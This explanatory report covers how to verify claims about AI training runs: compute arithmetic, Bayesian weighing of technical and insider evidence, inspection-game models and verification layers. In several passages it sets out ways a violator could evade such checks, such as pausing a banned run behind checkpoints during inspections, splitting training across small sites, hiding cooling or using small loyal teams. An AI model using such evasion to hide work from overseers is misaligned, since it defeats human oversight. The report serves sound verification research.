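# Verifying claims about large AI training runs with technical and insider evidence

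## What claims about a training run say, and who needs them checked

A training run is the continuous computation in which a developer adjusts an AI model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) using data or reinforcement learning. The longest and most expensive stage is usually pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs, for customers or inside the company. Training and inference happen on mostly the same chips in mostly the same buildings, and an outsider looking at such a building usually can't tell which is going on.

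Companies and governments make claims about training runs, and other people act on them. For example, a company announces that it has delayed its next run for safety reasons. A government may one day promise a rival that no training run on its territory exceeds a certain size. Verification means checking such claims against evidence. Some of the evidence is technical, such as satellite images, power readings and chip sales, and some comes from people who have worked on the project. The two kinds of evidence can be wrong in different ways, which is the main reason to combine them.

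### Scale, timing and purpose

Most claims about a training run concern its scale, timing or purpose, and evidence that settles one of these can be nearly useless for checking another.

Scale means the number of chips, the power they draw and the total arithmetic they do. The arithmetic is counted in FLOP, each of which is one operation on decimal numbers. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at approximately 10²⁵ FLOP, based on a count by the researchers Rahman, Owen and You.

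Timing claims say when a run started, paused or ended. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reprints his post and gives the dates as November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei added in the notes to his essay that smaller-scale research is continuing. Anthropic's data centers should therefore be busy during the delay whether or not the claim is true, so an outsider can learn very little about the claim from a picture of a busy data center.

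Claims about purpose cover whether the chips are training or running a model, whether the work is civilian or military, and whether some rule permits it. For example, Freedom Bunker reports that any newly trained Anthropic model that advances the frontier must now be kept out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Checking this would mean finding out what the copies of the model are being used for, because the building and its electricity bill could look the same either way. In its verification guide, *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement on AI development, describes a simpler claim, in which an operator says its chips only do inference. Most chips that can run an AI model can also train one, so owning them doesn't show whether the claim is true.

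### From chips and days to FLOP

Suppose a company puts 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips on one run for 90 days. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, in the 16-bit number format common in training. No run gets the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and hardware faults force restarts. Engineers call the share of peak speed that goes into useful work the utilization, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

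total FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds
= 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million
≈ 3 × 10²⁶

That is about thirty times the 2024 figure from Wasil and colleagues. The same cluster would finish a 10²⁵ run in just under three days.

Nvidia rates the chip at up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the server's other processors, memory, fans and networking brings the figure to roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need 130 megawatts (MW). This is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws. If cooling and other overheads add a fifth, the utility delivers 156 MW, and an analyst who forgets to subtract them will count 120,000 chips instead of 100,000.

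Few companies own only one type of chip, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100. A chip 2.5 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Newer chips also tend to do more arithmetic per watt, so 130 MW of later-generation chips can provide well over 100,000 H100-equivalents. A power reading therefore reveals little about computing capacity unless the chip model is also known.

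Now keep the building and the chips fixed and change only the utilization and the number of days:

| Utilization | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |

The largest of the nine totals is fifteen times the smallest, but a satellite image of the site would look the same for all of them. A run that is half as efficient and twice as long has the same total. The totals are also correct only if every chip on the site worked on the one run. If half of the chips were serving customers, every total would be halved.

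Wasil and colleagues think that a reasonably accurate measurement of the energy reaching a data center would give a reasonable estimate of the FLOP it completed, though they add that such coarse figures may only catch large violations. Even this looks optimistic for a single run. A record of energy use over time helps check the run's duration, since 130 MW for 90 days comes to about 280 gigawatt-hours and a 30-day run at the same power would use a third of that. But it doesn't establish the utilization or how much of the electricity went into training.

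The arithmetic is more useful for ruling things out. A site with 10,000 H100s, drawing about 13 MW, would need 900 days at 40% utilization to reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could not complete such a run alone in a quarter. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the longer study behind MIRI's guide, warn that distributed training could let sites of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites, drawing 6.5 MW each, would together hold 100,000 chips, as many as the big building. It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that it will work with minimal loss of efficiency, because they want their proposals to work even in the pessimistic case.

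### Declared sites and undeclared ones

Checking a declared activity is different from ruling out an undeclared one, because inspectors know where the declared activity takes place. They can go there, count the chips and ask for the logs.

Scher and Thiergart describe one way to do this, which they call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier tests the register, and together they work out whether the unexplained chip-hours are enough for a forbidden run. Suppose an agreement bans runs over 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, such a run takes about 69 million H100-hours. The 100,000-chip site above has 216 million in 90 days, so the operator must account convincingly for at least 147 million, a little over two thirds. If a cheat could reach 50% utilization, the forbidden run would take only 56 million hours, and the operator would have to account for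 about three quarters.

The same site could finish the forbidden run in 29 days. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, but an inspector who came once a quarter could arrive two months too late.

None of this is ready to use. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-center computation would be unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also think most of their mechanisms need years of research before use, although they expect physical access to substitute for much of the missing technology.

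A verifier does not know where an undeclared training run would take place. To conclude that a country is not training above the limit, the verifier needs some confidence about every place that could hold enough chips, including undeclared data centers, which their owners have not reported to those entitled to know about them. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a violation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that secret data centers can be found reliably, and would rather track chips from the few factories that make them. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared imaging, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask, but they also list ways to evade detection, including building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water.

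Anthropic's claim of a delay is partly of this harder kind, because it means that a certain computation is not happening on any cluster the company owns or rents. An outsider with satellite images would have to rule out that computation at every cluster. An engineer on the pretraining team would probably know whether it was running.

Methods of checking these claims differ in whose permission they need. National technical means are a state's own remote ways of collecting information, such as satellites and signals interception, which don't require access to the other state's territory. Access-based methods, such as inspections, log audits and interviews, need the agreement of the party under suspicion. Insider evidence is information from people with direct access to the project, whether they report it openly, answer an inspector, leak, defect or work for a foreign intelligence service.

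Wasil and colleagues classify whistleblowers as national technical means because a government can listen to one without asking anyone's permission. That makes sense if methods are sorted by whether they require consent, but it groups whistleblowers with infrared cameras. The two need very different handling, since a whistleblower may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

### Who wants the checks, as of December 2026

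There appears to be no binding international agreement that limits AI training and provides for verification. No government has announced one, and what the United States and China have agreed to so far is much more limited.

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this wording and prints both governments' versions, in which the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to swap best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such a swap would be useful, but it would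 not give either side a way to check the size of the other's training runs.

A US-China treaty with inspectors does not look close. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The only concrete commitment Bessent described afterwards was that humans should always take part in military decisions, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the day of the meeting Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

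People are calling for verification tools before there is an international agreement to verify. In July, over a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, which quotes it, says any eventual US-China deal would need such tools for verification. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, but they still list verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" among seven areas where the government should act now. They argue that without preparation, pacing won't be an option if it turns out to be necessary.

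Britain wants something broader. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking a compact on AI at the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists "independent verification of development" among his principles. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* describes the same principle as independent experts assessing how well companies manage risks. This is a check on companies' conduct and might not involve counting chips. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying a Politico analysis, reports that few people know what form the compact will take.

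Export control agencies already have rules to enforce, and they now need to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. The United States restricts which Nvidia chips Chinese buyers can get. TechRadar reports that the Commerce Department has added restrictions on access through overseas data centers, because Chinese organizations could rent computing capacity there without buying the hardware.

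Domestic regulators care about scale because some of their rules depend on it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Newer proposals depend on timing and purpose. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Fist and colleagues. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor. A regulator enforcing that would have to establish the day training ended and what the model did for the next two or three months, neither of which can be determined from the size of a building.

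MIRI expects some of the tools designed for treaties to be more than is needed domestically, since companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the law. FLOP may not remain the only measure. OpenAI has proposed pacing the industry by pretraining perplexity, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and checking it would require access to the model itself.

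Investors have only recently joined those who need such claims checked. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News, and eleven days later Amodei announced the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Shareholders have an interest in whether all of this is accurate, but for now they must rely mostly on the company's word.

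## How separate pieces of evidence add up

Outsiders usually get pieces of evidence about what a training run involves, most of them weak, rather than proof. For example, a satellite image might show a big new building with a lot of cooling equipment, and a former employee might say that the company is training something it hasn't declared. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the correct way to combine the two. Together they can be much stronger evidence than either one alone, or barely stronger, depending on where they came from.

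### Odds and likelihood ratios

The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and in odds form the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a certain pattern of cooling equipment appears at 50% of sites that host a banned run and at 10% of sites that don't, seeing it has a likelihood ratio of 5. A rarer pattern that appears at 5% of sites with a banned run and 1% of sites without one also has a ratio of 5, so it is equally strong evidence when an analyst sees it.

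Suppose an analyst thinks a site has a 1% chance of hosting a banned run. A satellite image with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. An insider's report with a ratio of 10 then raises the odds to 50:99, or about 34%. The report alone would have raised the probability to only about 9%.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the evidence is independent, meaning that the errors in the two pieces do not share a cause. Suppose the insider is a contractor who never entered the server hall and inferred that the run existed after seeing the same image in a news story. He would have said the same thing whether or not the run existed, so once the analyst has the image, his report has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays near 5%. If he also noticed something odd at work, his report might have a ratio of 2, which would raise the probability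 to 9%.

How the insider came to believe what he says matters a lot, because a verifier with only one inspection available would probably use it on a site with a 34% chance of a banned run but not on one with a 5% chance. The ratios are also guesses, because nobody has a collection of known banned runs to measure them on. If the true ratio for an independent insider were 3 instead of 10, the two pieces of evidence together would give a 13% chance.

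### Why a tip and a sensor help each other

Suppose there is one undeclared data center among a million large buildings. A sensor detects a real data center 90% of the time. Its false alarm rate, the share of other buildings it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. An alarm from this sensor is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 900. But 0.1% of a million is 1,000, so the verifier gets about 1,000 false alarms and at most one real one. Any particular flagged building has less than a 0.1% chance of being the undeclared data center. The chance is this low because the base rate, the share of buildings that are undeclared data centers to begin with, is one in a million.

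A tip changes the base rate. If an insider truthfully says that the data center is one of 500 buildings in a district, the verifier can point the same sensor at only those 500 and expect an average of 0.5 false alarms.

| Search | Expected real alarms | Expected false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million buildings, no tip | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| 500 buildings, tip certainly true | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% |
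| 500 buildings, tip 50% likely to be true | 0.45 | 0.5 | 47% |

The tip alone gives each building on the list a 0.2% chance, which is too low to justify a visit. The tip doesn't need to be very reliable, because even if it is only 50% likely to be true, an alarm at a listed building is real almost half the time, and most verifiers would visit on those odds.

The sensor also helps check the tip. If it flags nothing among the 500 buildings, the chance that the tip was true drops from 50% to about 9%. The verifier then has reason to trust the source less, but is back to searching the other 999,500 buildings.

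All of this depends on how the insider made the list. If he picked 500 buildings because they draw a lot of power and have rows of cooling units on the roof, they are also the buildings most likely to cause false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 5% within the list, the verifier would expect 25 false alarms, and an alarm would be real less than 4% of the time even if the tip were true. A list based on something the sensor doesn't measure, such as delivery records, would be much more useful. Running the same sensor again doesn't help much, because it will mistake the same cold-storage warehouses for data centers.

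### What silence proves

Finding nothing is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a real violation was to be detected. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a country is carrying out a banned run. If a search would find the run 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and the probability falls to about 1%. If the only evidence is that no employee has come forward, and an employee would do so in 5% of real cases, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

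An analyst can also decide that a violator would hide so well that no evidence would appear whether or not there was a violation. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 1. This is coherent, but the analyst's belief then rests entirely on what he thought before he looked. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war this way. To treat silence as a sign of guilt, the analyst would have to believe that innocent countries produce more suspicious evidence than guilty ones.

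Refusing an inspection is harder to interpret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), notes that a verifier could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation. This presumption is weaker the more often innocent parties refuse, and a company with a model worth billions has an innocent reason to keep foreign inspectors away from it. If every violator refuses and half of the innocent parties do too, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of only 2. An agreement could make refusal stronger evidence by making inspections safe enough that innocent parties have little to lose by accepting them.

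### Detection in time

An inspector can reach the correct answer too late. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) takes its statement of the inspector's aim from a 1972 document of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The aim is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". A mathematical model can represent this by counting the time between the start of a violation and its discovery, or by setting a deadline after which discovery counts as failure.

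For AI, the deadline seems right if the verifier wants to stop the run, because once the run finishes, the operator has a file of parameters that it can copy and hide. Elapsed time seems right if the verifier would respond by catching up, because each extra month of secrecy adds to the violator's lead.

At the 100,000-chip site discussed earlier, a banned run needs 29 days. Suppose inspectors visit once every 90 days at a random moment and always recognize a banned run, and the operator also starts its run at a random moment. The chance that a visit falls within the run is 32%. If the inspectors then need ten days to analyze the logs and their government needs another week to act, only a visit in the first 12 days allows action before the run ends, and the chance drops to 13%. Delay also limits the use of human sources. An engineer who takes two months to decide to report the run may give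 perfect evidence a month after it ended.

### When the violator watches the inspector

Even 13% is too high, because it assumes a random start, and a sensible violator would wait for the inspectors to leave and start the next morning. Inspection games are mathematical models of this kind of contest, between an inspector with limited resources and a violator who responds to the inspector's actions. Work on them began in the 1960s with studies for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. *Chapter 51 Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses, including insurance auditing and environmental surveillance.

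Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket inspectors in Munich, whose fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. He suspects that habitual fare dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone. He then gives a simple model of a treaty. A state gains d if it violates the treaty undetected, loses b if inspectors catch it, and gets nothing if it complies. Inspectors deter the violation if:

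probability of detection > d / (b + d)

A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the punishment is four times the gain, but inspectors need more than an 80% chance if the gain is four times the punishment. This is a problem for AI agreements because a government that expects a banned model to give it a decisive lead may consider any likely sanction small by comparison. Nobody can measure d very well, and it may change during an agreement as AI improves.

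Adding false alarms to the model gives a stranger result. When neither side can settle on a fixed choice, the violator cheats some of the time, and the odds of cheating are:

odds of a violation = (cost of a false alarm / harm that detection averts) ÷ likelihood ratio of an alarm

Suppose a false alarm does the inspector 1 unit of harm and catching a violation averts 9 units. If a sensor's alarms have a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds of a violation before an alarm are 1 to 90. If the ratio is 100, they are 1 to 900. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an alarm are 1 to 9, or 10%, in both cases. The better sensor makes violations rarer, so its alarms are no more convincing. A violator who knows what the sensors can do will therefore change the 1% in the satellite example.

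Avenhaus also models the timing of inspections at a facility that gets a thorough check at the end of each year and one lighter visit before that. Suppose the visit always detects a violation and never raises a false alarm. If the violator can see the visit happen, the inspector should come at mid-year, and a violator who starts on 1 January or just after the visit goes undetected for six months. If the violator can't tell when the visit took place, the inspector does better by choosing the date at random, which cuts the violator's average time undetected to about 4.4 months. Both delays are far longer than a 29-day training run. To catch a run that short, inspectors whose visits the violator can see would have to come every four weeks, and if the run began just after one visit, the next would come only about a day before it ended. This is a good argument for permanent sensors on the site.

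Many arms control treaties give inspectors a fixed number of visits. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyzes what happens when the violator keeps track of how many have been used. Suppose the inspector has one visit for three months, a violation takes a month, a visit in that month always catches it, and the penalty equals the gain. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first month with probability 1/4. If he hasn't, he visits in the second month with probability 1/3, and if he still hasn't, he visits in the third. The violator can still expect half of what a successful violation is worth, for example by waiting until the visit has happened and then cheating, which works whenever the visit falls in the first two months.

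In a version where a detected violation hurts both sides, von Stengel finds that an inspector does better by committing to the random schedule in advance, because the violator then obeys the rules until the visits run out and cheats only afterward. A treaty should therefore keep the visits from visibly running out, for example by adding a new one whenever the inspector uses one.

Some of this carries over well to AI. Von Stengel lets the rewards differ between violations, so the last theft of nuclear material needed for a bomb can be worth the most. AI training is similar in that a half-trained model is worth much less than a finished one. But he also assumes that an inspector who visits during a violation always catches it. Training software regularly saves the state of a run, so an operator could load an innocent job while the inspectors are at the gate and resume the banned run after they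 leave. A visit would then catch the violation only if the inspectors could also check reliable records of what the chips had been doing.

Counting inspectors' visits is less useful to a violator when insiders might talk. The violator can see inspectors arrive, but it usually can't see an employee talking to them. A possible informant is therefore somewhat like the hidden visit in Avenhaus's timing model, although the inspector can't choose when an informant speaks. Avenhaus also warns that small changes in what the violator knows led to totally different solutions, so a treaty shouldn't use the numbers from these games directly.

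### What inspections give away

Frequent surprise visits and permanent sensors would solve many of these problems, but states often refuse them. Coe and Vaynman argue that states can have good reasons to refuse, because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. For example, a visit to a military base also shows an enemy how to attack it.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and another may monitor it, though they find similar results when both can do both. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it (the transparency requirement), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal (the security requirement). More openness makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both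 states would prefer one to an arms race.

The transparency requirement depends on how fast cheating works. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, τ the chance that monitors catch an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet, G what the cheater gains from the new weapons, and S the most that it can lose when the deal ends. If we leave out the cost of arming and the discounting of future gains, complying pays when:

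[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Suppose G is three times S. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success per period, monitors must catch at least 22% of attempts. If that chance doubles to 20%, the detection rate they need more than doubles, to at least 50%.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, since battleships take years to build and spies could see them in the dockyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were, a shortage its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

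The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how states that worry about exposing secrets can still agree to inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place, then realized that it couldn't accept its own proposal. Negotiators later settled for giving inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets.

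This is decent evidence that the trade-off has blocked agreements, although it comes from a few negotiations and relies on what officials believed. The Soviet case suggests that officials can overestimate the danger, so a trade-off that looks hopeless might improve without any new technology.

Large AI training looks like a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for activities that resemble civilian ones and take place next to other secrets. Most AI chips do civilian work, and a data center that trains a model also holds the model's parameters and the code that produced it. A spy who copies the parameters has the model itself, whereas one who steals drawings from a missile factory still has to build the missile.

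The location and size of data centers are less sensitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. An agreement on the number and size of very large sites might therefore work somewhat like the warship treaties, with each side mostly watching from outside. Neither side would learn much about what the chips were doing, and a state could get around the agreement by spreading its training over many small sites.

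For rules about what the chips do, Baker and colleagues propose something like the sensor at the missile factory. The verifier supplies and secures a small cluster of computers, and the inspected party controls everything that leaves it. The cluster runs the verifier's tests on the party's models, data and code, and outputs little more than a pass or fail. If this worked, inspectors could learn whether a model broke the rules without learning how to build it. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attacker.

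A neutral inspectorate might also help, since it could tell each side only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would remove the trade-off in principle, provided both states trusted the inspectorate to keep what it learned secret. It would probably know less than a great power's spies, though Baker and colleagues suggest that states could share intelligence with it.

### Six layers and their common causes of failure

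Baker and colleagues claim that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. They based this claim on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and did not test the layers. The right-hand column below lists some ways a violator might defeat each layer.

| Layer | How it works | What could defeat it |
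|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work that the verifier can check | Chips outside the system; hidden flaws in the chips |
| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data passing between chips | Chips outside the system; compromised analysis computers |
| Analog sensors | Sensors measure power use and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Chips outside the system; compromised analysis computers |
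| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations confidentially | A small, loyal team |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | A small, loyal team that lies well |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted signals and hacking | A small, loyal team; strong counterintelligence |

Satellite images are not among the layers because Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement. A full layer has to do four jobs: check that declared work was done as described, check that it obeys the rules, rule out undeclared work in known data centers, and rule out hidden data centers. Satellites can help with the last job but can't fully do any of the four.

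The four jobs also limit how much redundant checks can help. A violator needs only one way to cheat, so it will exploit whichever job the verifier does worst. If the verifier would catch 99% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centers, a violator who knows this will hide a data center and be caught about 30% of the time. Adding another excellent check on declarations would not raise that rate.

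Now suppose each of the six layers misses a violation half the time. If the failures are independent, all six miss it with probability 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, so six mediocre layers would make a very good system. If there is also a 10% chance of some common cause that defeats all six, the chance of missing the violation rises to about 11%. Nearly all of that comes from the common cause, so improving the individual layers would hardly help.

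A single cause seems unlikely to defeat all six layers, but some could plausibly defeat three. The three technical layers all require the verifier to know where the chips are or control what they can do. Chips from before the agreement are a problem for all three, although Baker and colleagues think verifiers could perhaps trace many of them. They also acknowledge that training spread over thousands of consumer devices would undermine the technical layers together. The layers that rely on people might still work in that case, since such a scattered project would probably need many accomplices.

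Using a small team could weaken three kinds of evidence at once. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. But a state could give a banned run to a few carefully chosen people and watch them closely, leaving fewer possible whistleblowers, fewer people to interview and fewer targets for foreign spies. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could automate much of the engineering and reduce the number of people needed, although someone would still have to build and maintain the data centers.

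The technical and human layers also support each other. Baker and colleagues point out that a state needs people to tamper with its chips, and any of them might talk. This makes the technical layers harder to defeat as long as the human layers work. But a state with a small, loyal team would find both kinds easier to defeat, so the two groups aren't fully independent either.

Layers can also share a source without anyone noticing. An unhappy engineer might call the whistleblower line, hint at the same thing in an interview and talk to a foreign intelligence service. Three layers would then point to a violation, and a verifier who multiplied three likelihood ratios would count one person three times. If the engineer was wrong, all three reports would be wrong. Confidentiality makes this mistake more likely, because an intelligence service usually won't name its source.

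Baker and colleagues want outside experts to attack the proposed systems before states rely on them. Attacking one layer at a time would find many flaws, but it wouldn't show whether the layers fail together. If tests found that each of the six layers misses half of all violations, the chance that all six miss a given violation could be anything from zero to 50%. To find out, a single team would have to try to hide a run from all six at once.

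## Sizing known data centers from satellite images and permits

Satellite images of a known data center are some of the easiest evidence to get, because anyone can buy them without the owner's consent. But they show only the outside of a building, and most claims about training runs concern the chips inside. The analyst has to estimate the power from the equipment around the building, then estimate the number of chips from the power, and either estimate can be wrong.

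The research organization Epoch AI describes the most detailed public method in *Methodology*, the guide to its database of large AI data centers.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually hears of a site from the news, a company announcement or a local record, then looks for it in images. For example, its researchers learned from press reports that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the nearby buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon data center in Indiana.

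An AI data center can look a lot like a warehouse, except that it has cooling equipment with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the heat has to leave the building. On images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, the researchers can identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and count the fans on each. They then estimate how much heat one unit can remove from the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area, using a statistical model that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. The rest is arithmetic:

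IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. By default, the researchers use a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

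At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of one building's cooling capacity closely matched a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit lists a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, or about 212 MW under standard conversions. This match only tests the step from fans to cooling capacity and doesn't show how much power the chips were drawing.

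The next step is to turn power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the rest of the server and the network. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts then accounts for 1,740 watts of IT power, so a building with 100 MW of IT power holds about 57,000 of them. The same building holds about 82,000 chips rated at 700 watts.

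The images don't show which chips a data center uses, but sometimes the company has disclosed it. Otherwise, the researchers guess from their data on which companies own which chips, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after they are sold. For example, they assume that a Microsoft site operating by the second quarter of 2025 is full of Nvidia B200s. Finally, they convert the total to H100-equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic.

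Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so most American data centers need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Many operators buy enough backup to run the whole site, in which case the total generator capacity is close to the site's peak power. This estimate is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centers now install much less backup than they would need to run the whole site. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings, but the plans can change after the application is filed.

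### How far off the estimates are

The product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where its researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect. When they compared the model's estimates with other figures, such as those based on the number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures.

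These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers tuned it partly on the same reference data after finding larger errors at first. They also estimate that the model's figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which seems like the better number to use. For a site estimated at 130 MW, enough for 100,000 H100s, that range is 93 to 182 MW, or 71,000 to 140,000 chips. A training run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would then take between three and six weeks.

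The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of power. They caught the error because that figure is unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error that only doubled the estimate. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though such a building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

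As far as anyone knows, none of these owners was trying to deceive the people counting the cooling fans. A government breaking a treaty might try to, for example by hiding its cooling equipment, and nobody has measured how well the method would work against such concealment.

Combining several sources can narrow the range. For the Stargate campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from the cooling and chip models. A permit and a company report can both repeat the same outdated engineering plan, so adding a count of cooling fans to either one provides more evidence than combining the two documents.

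### Ajman and Colossus

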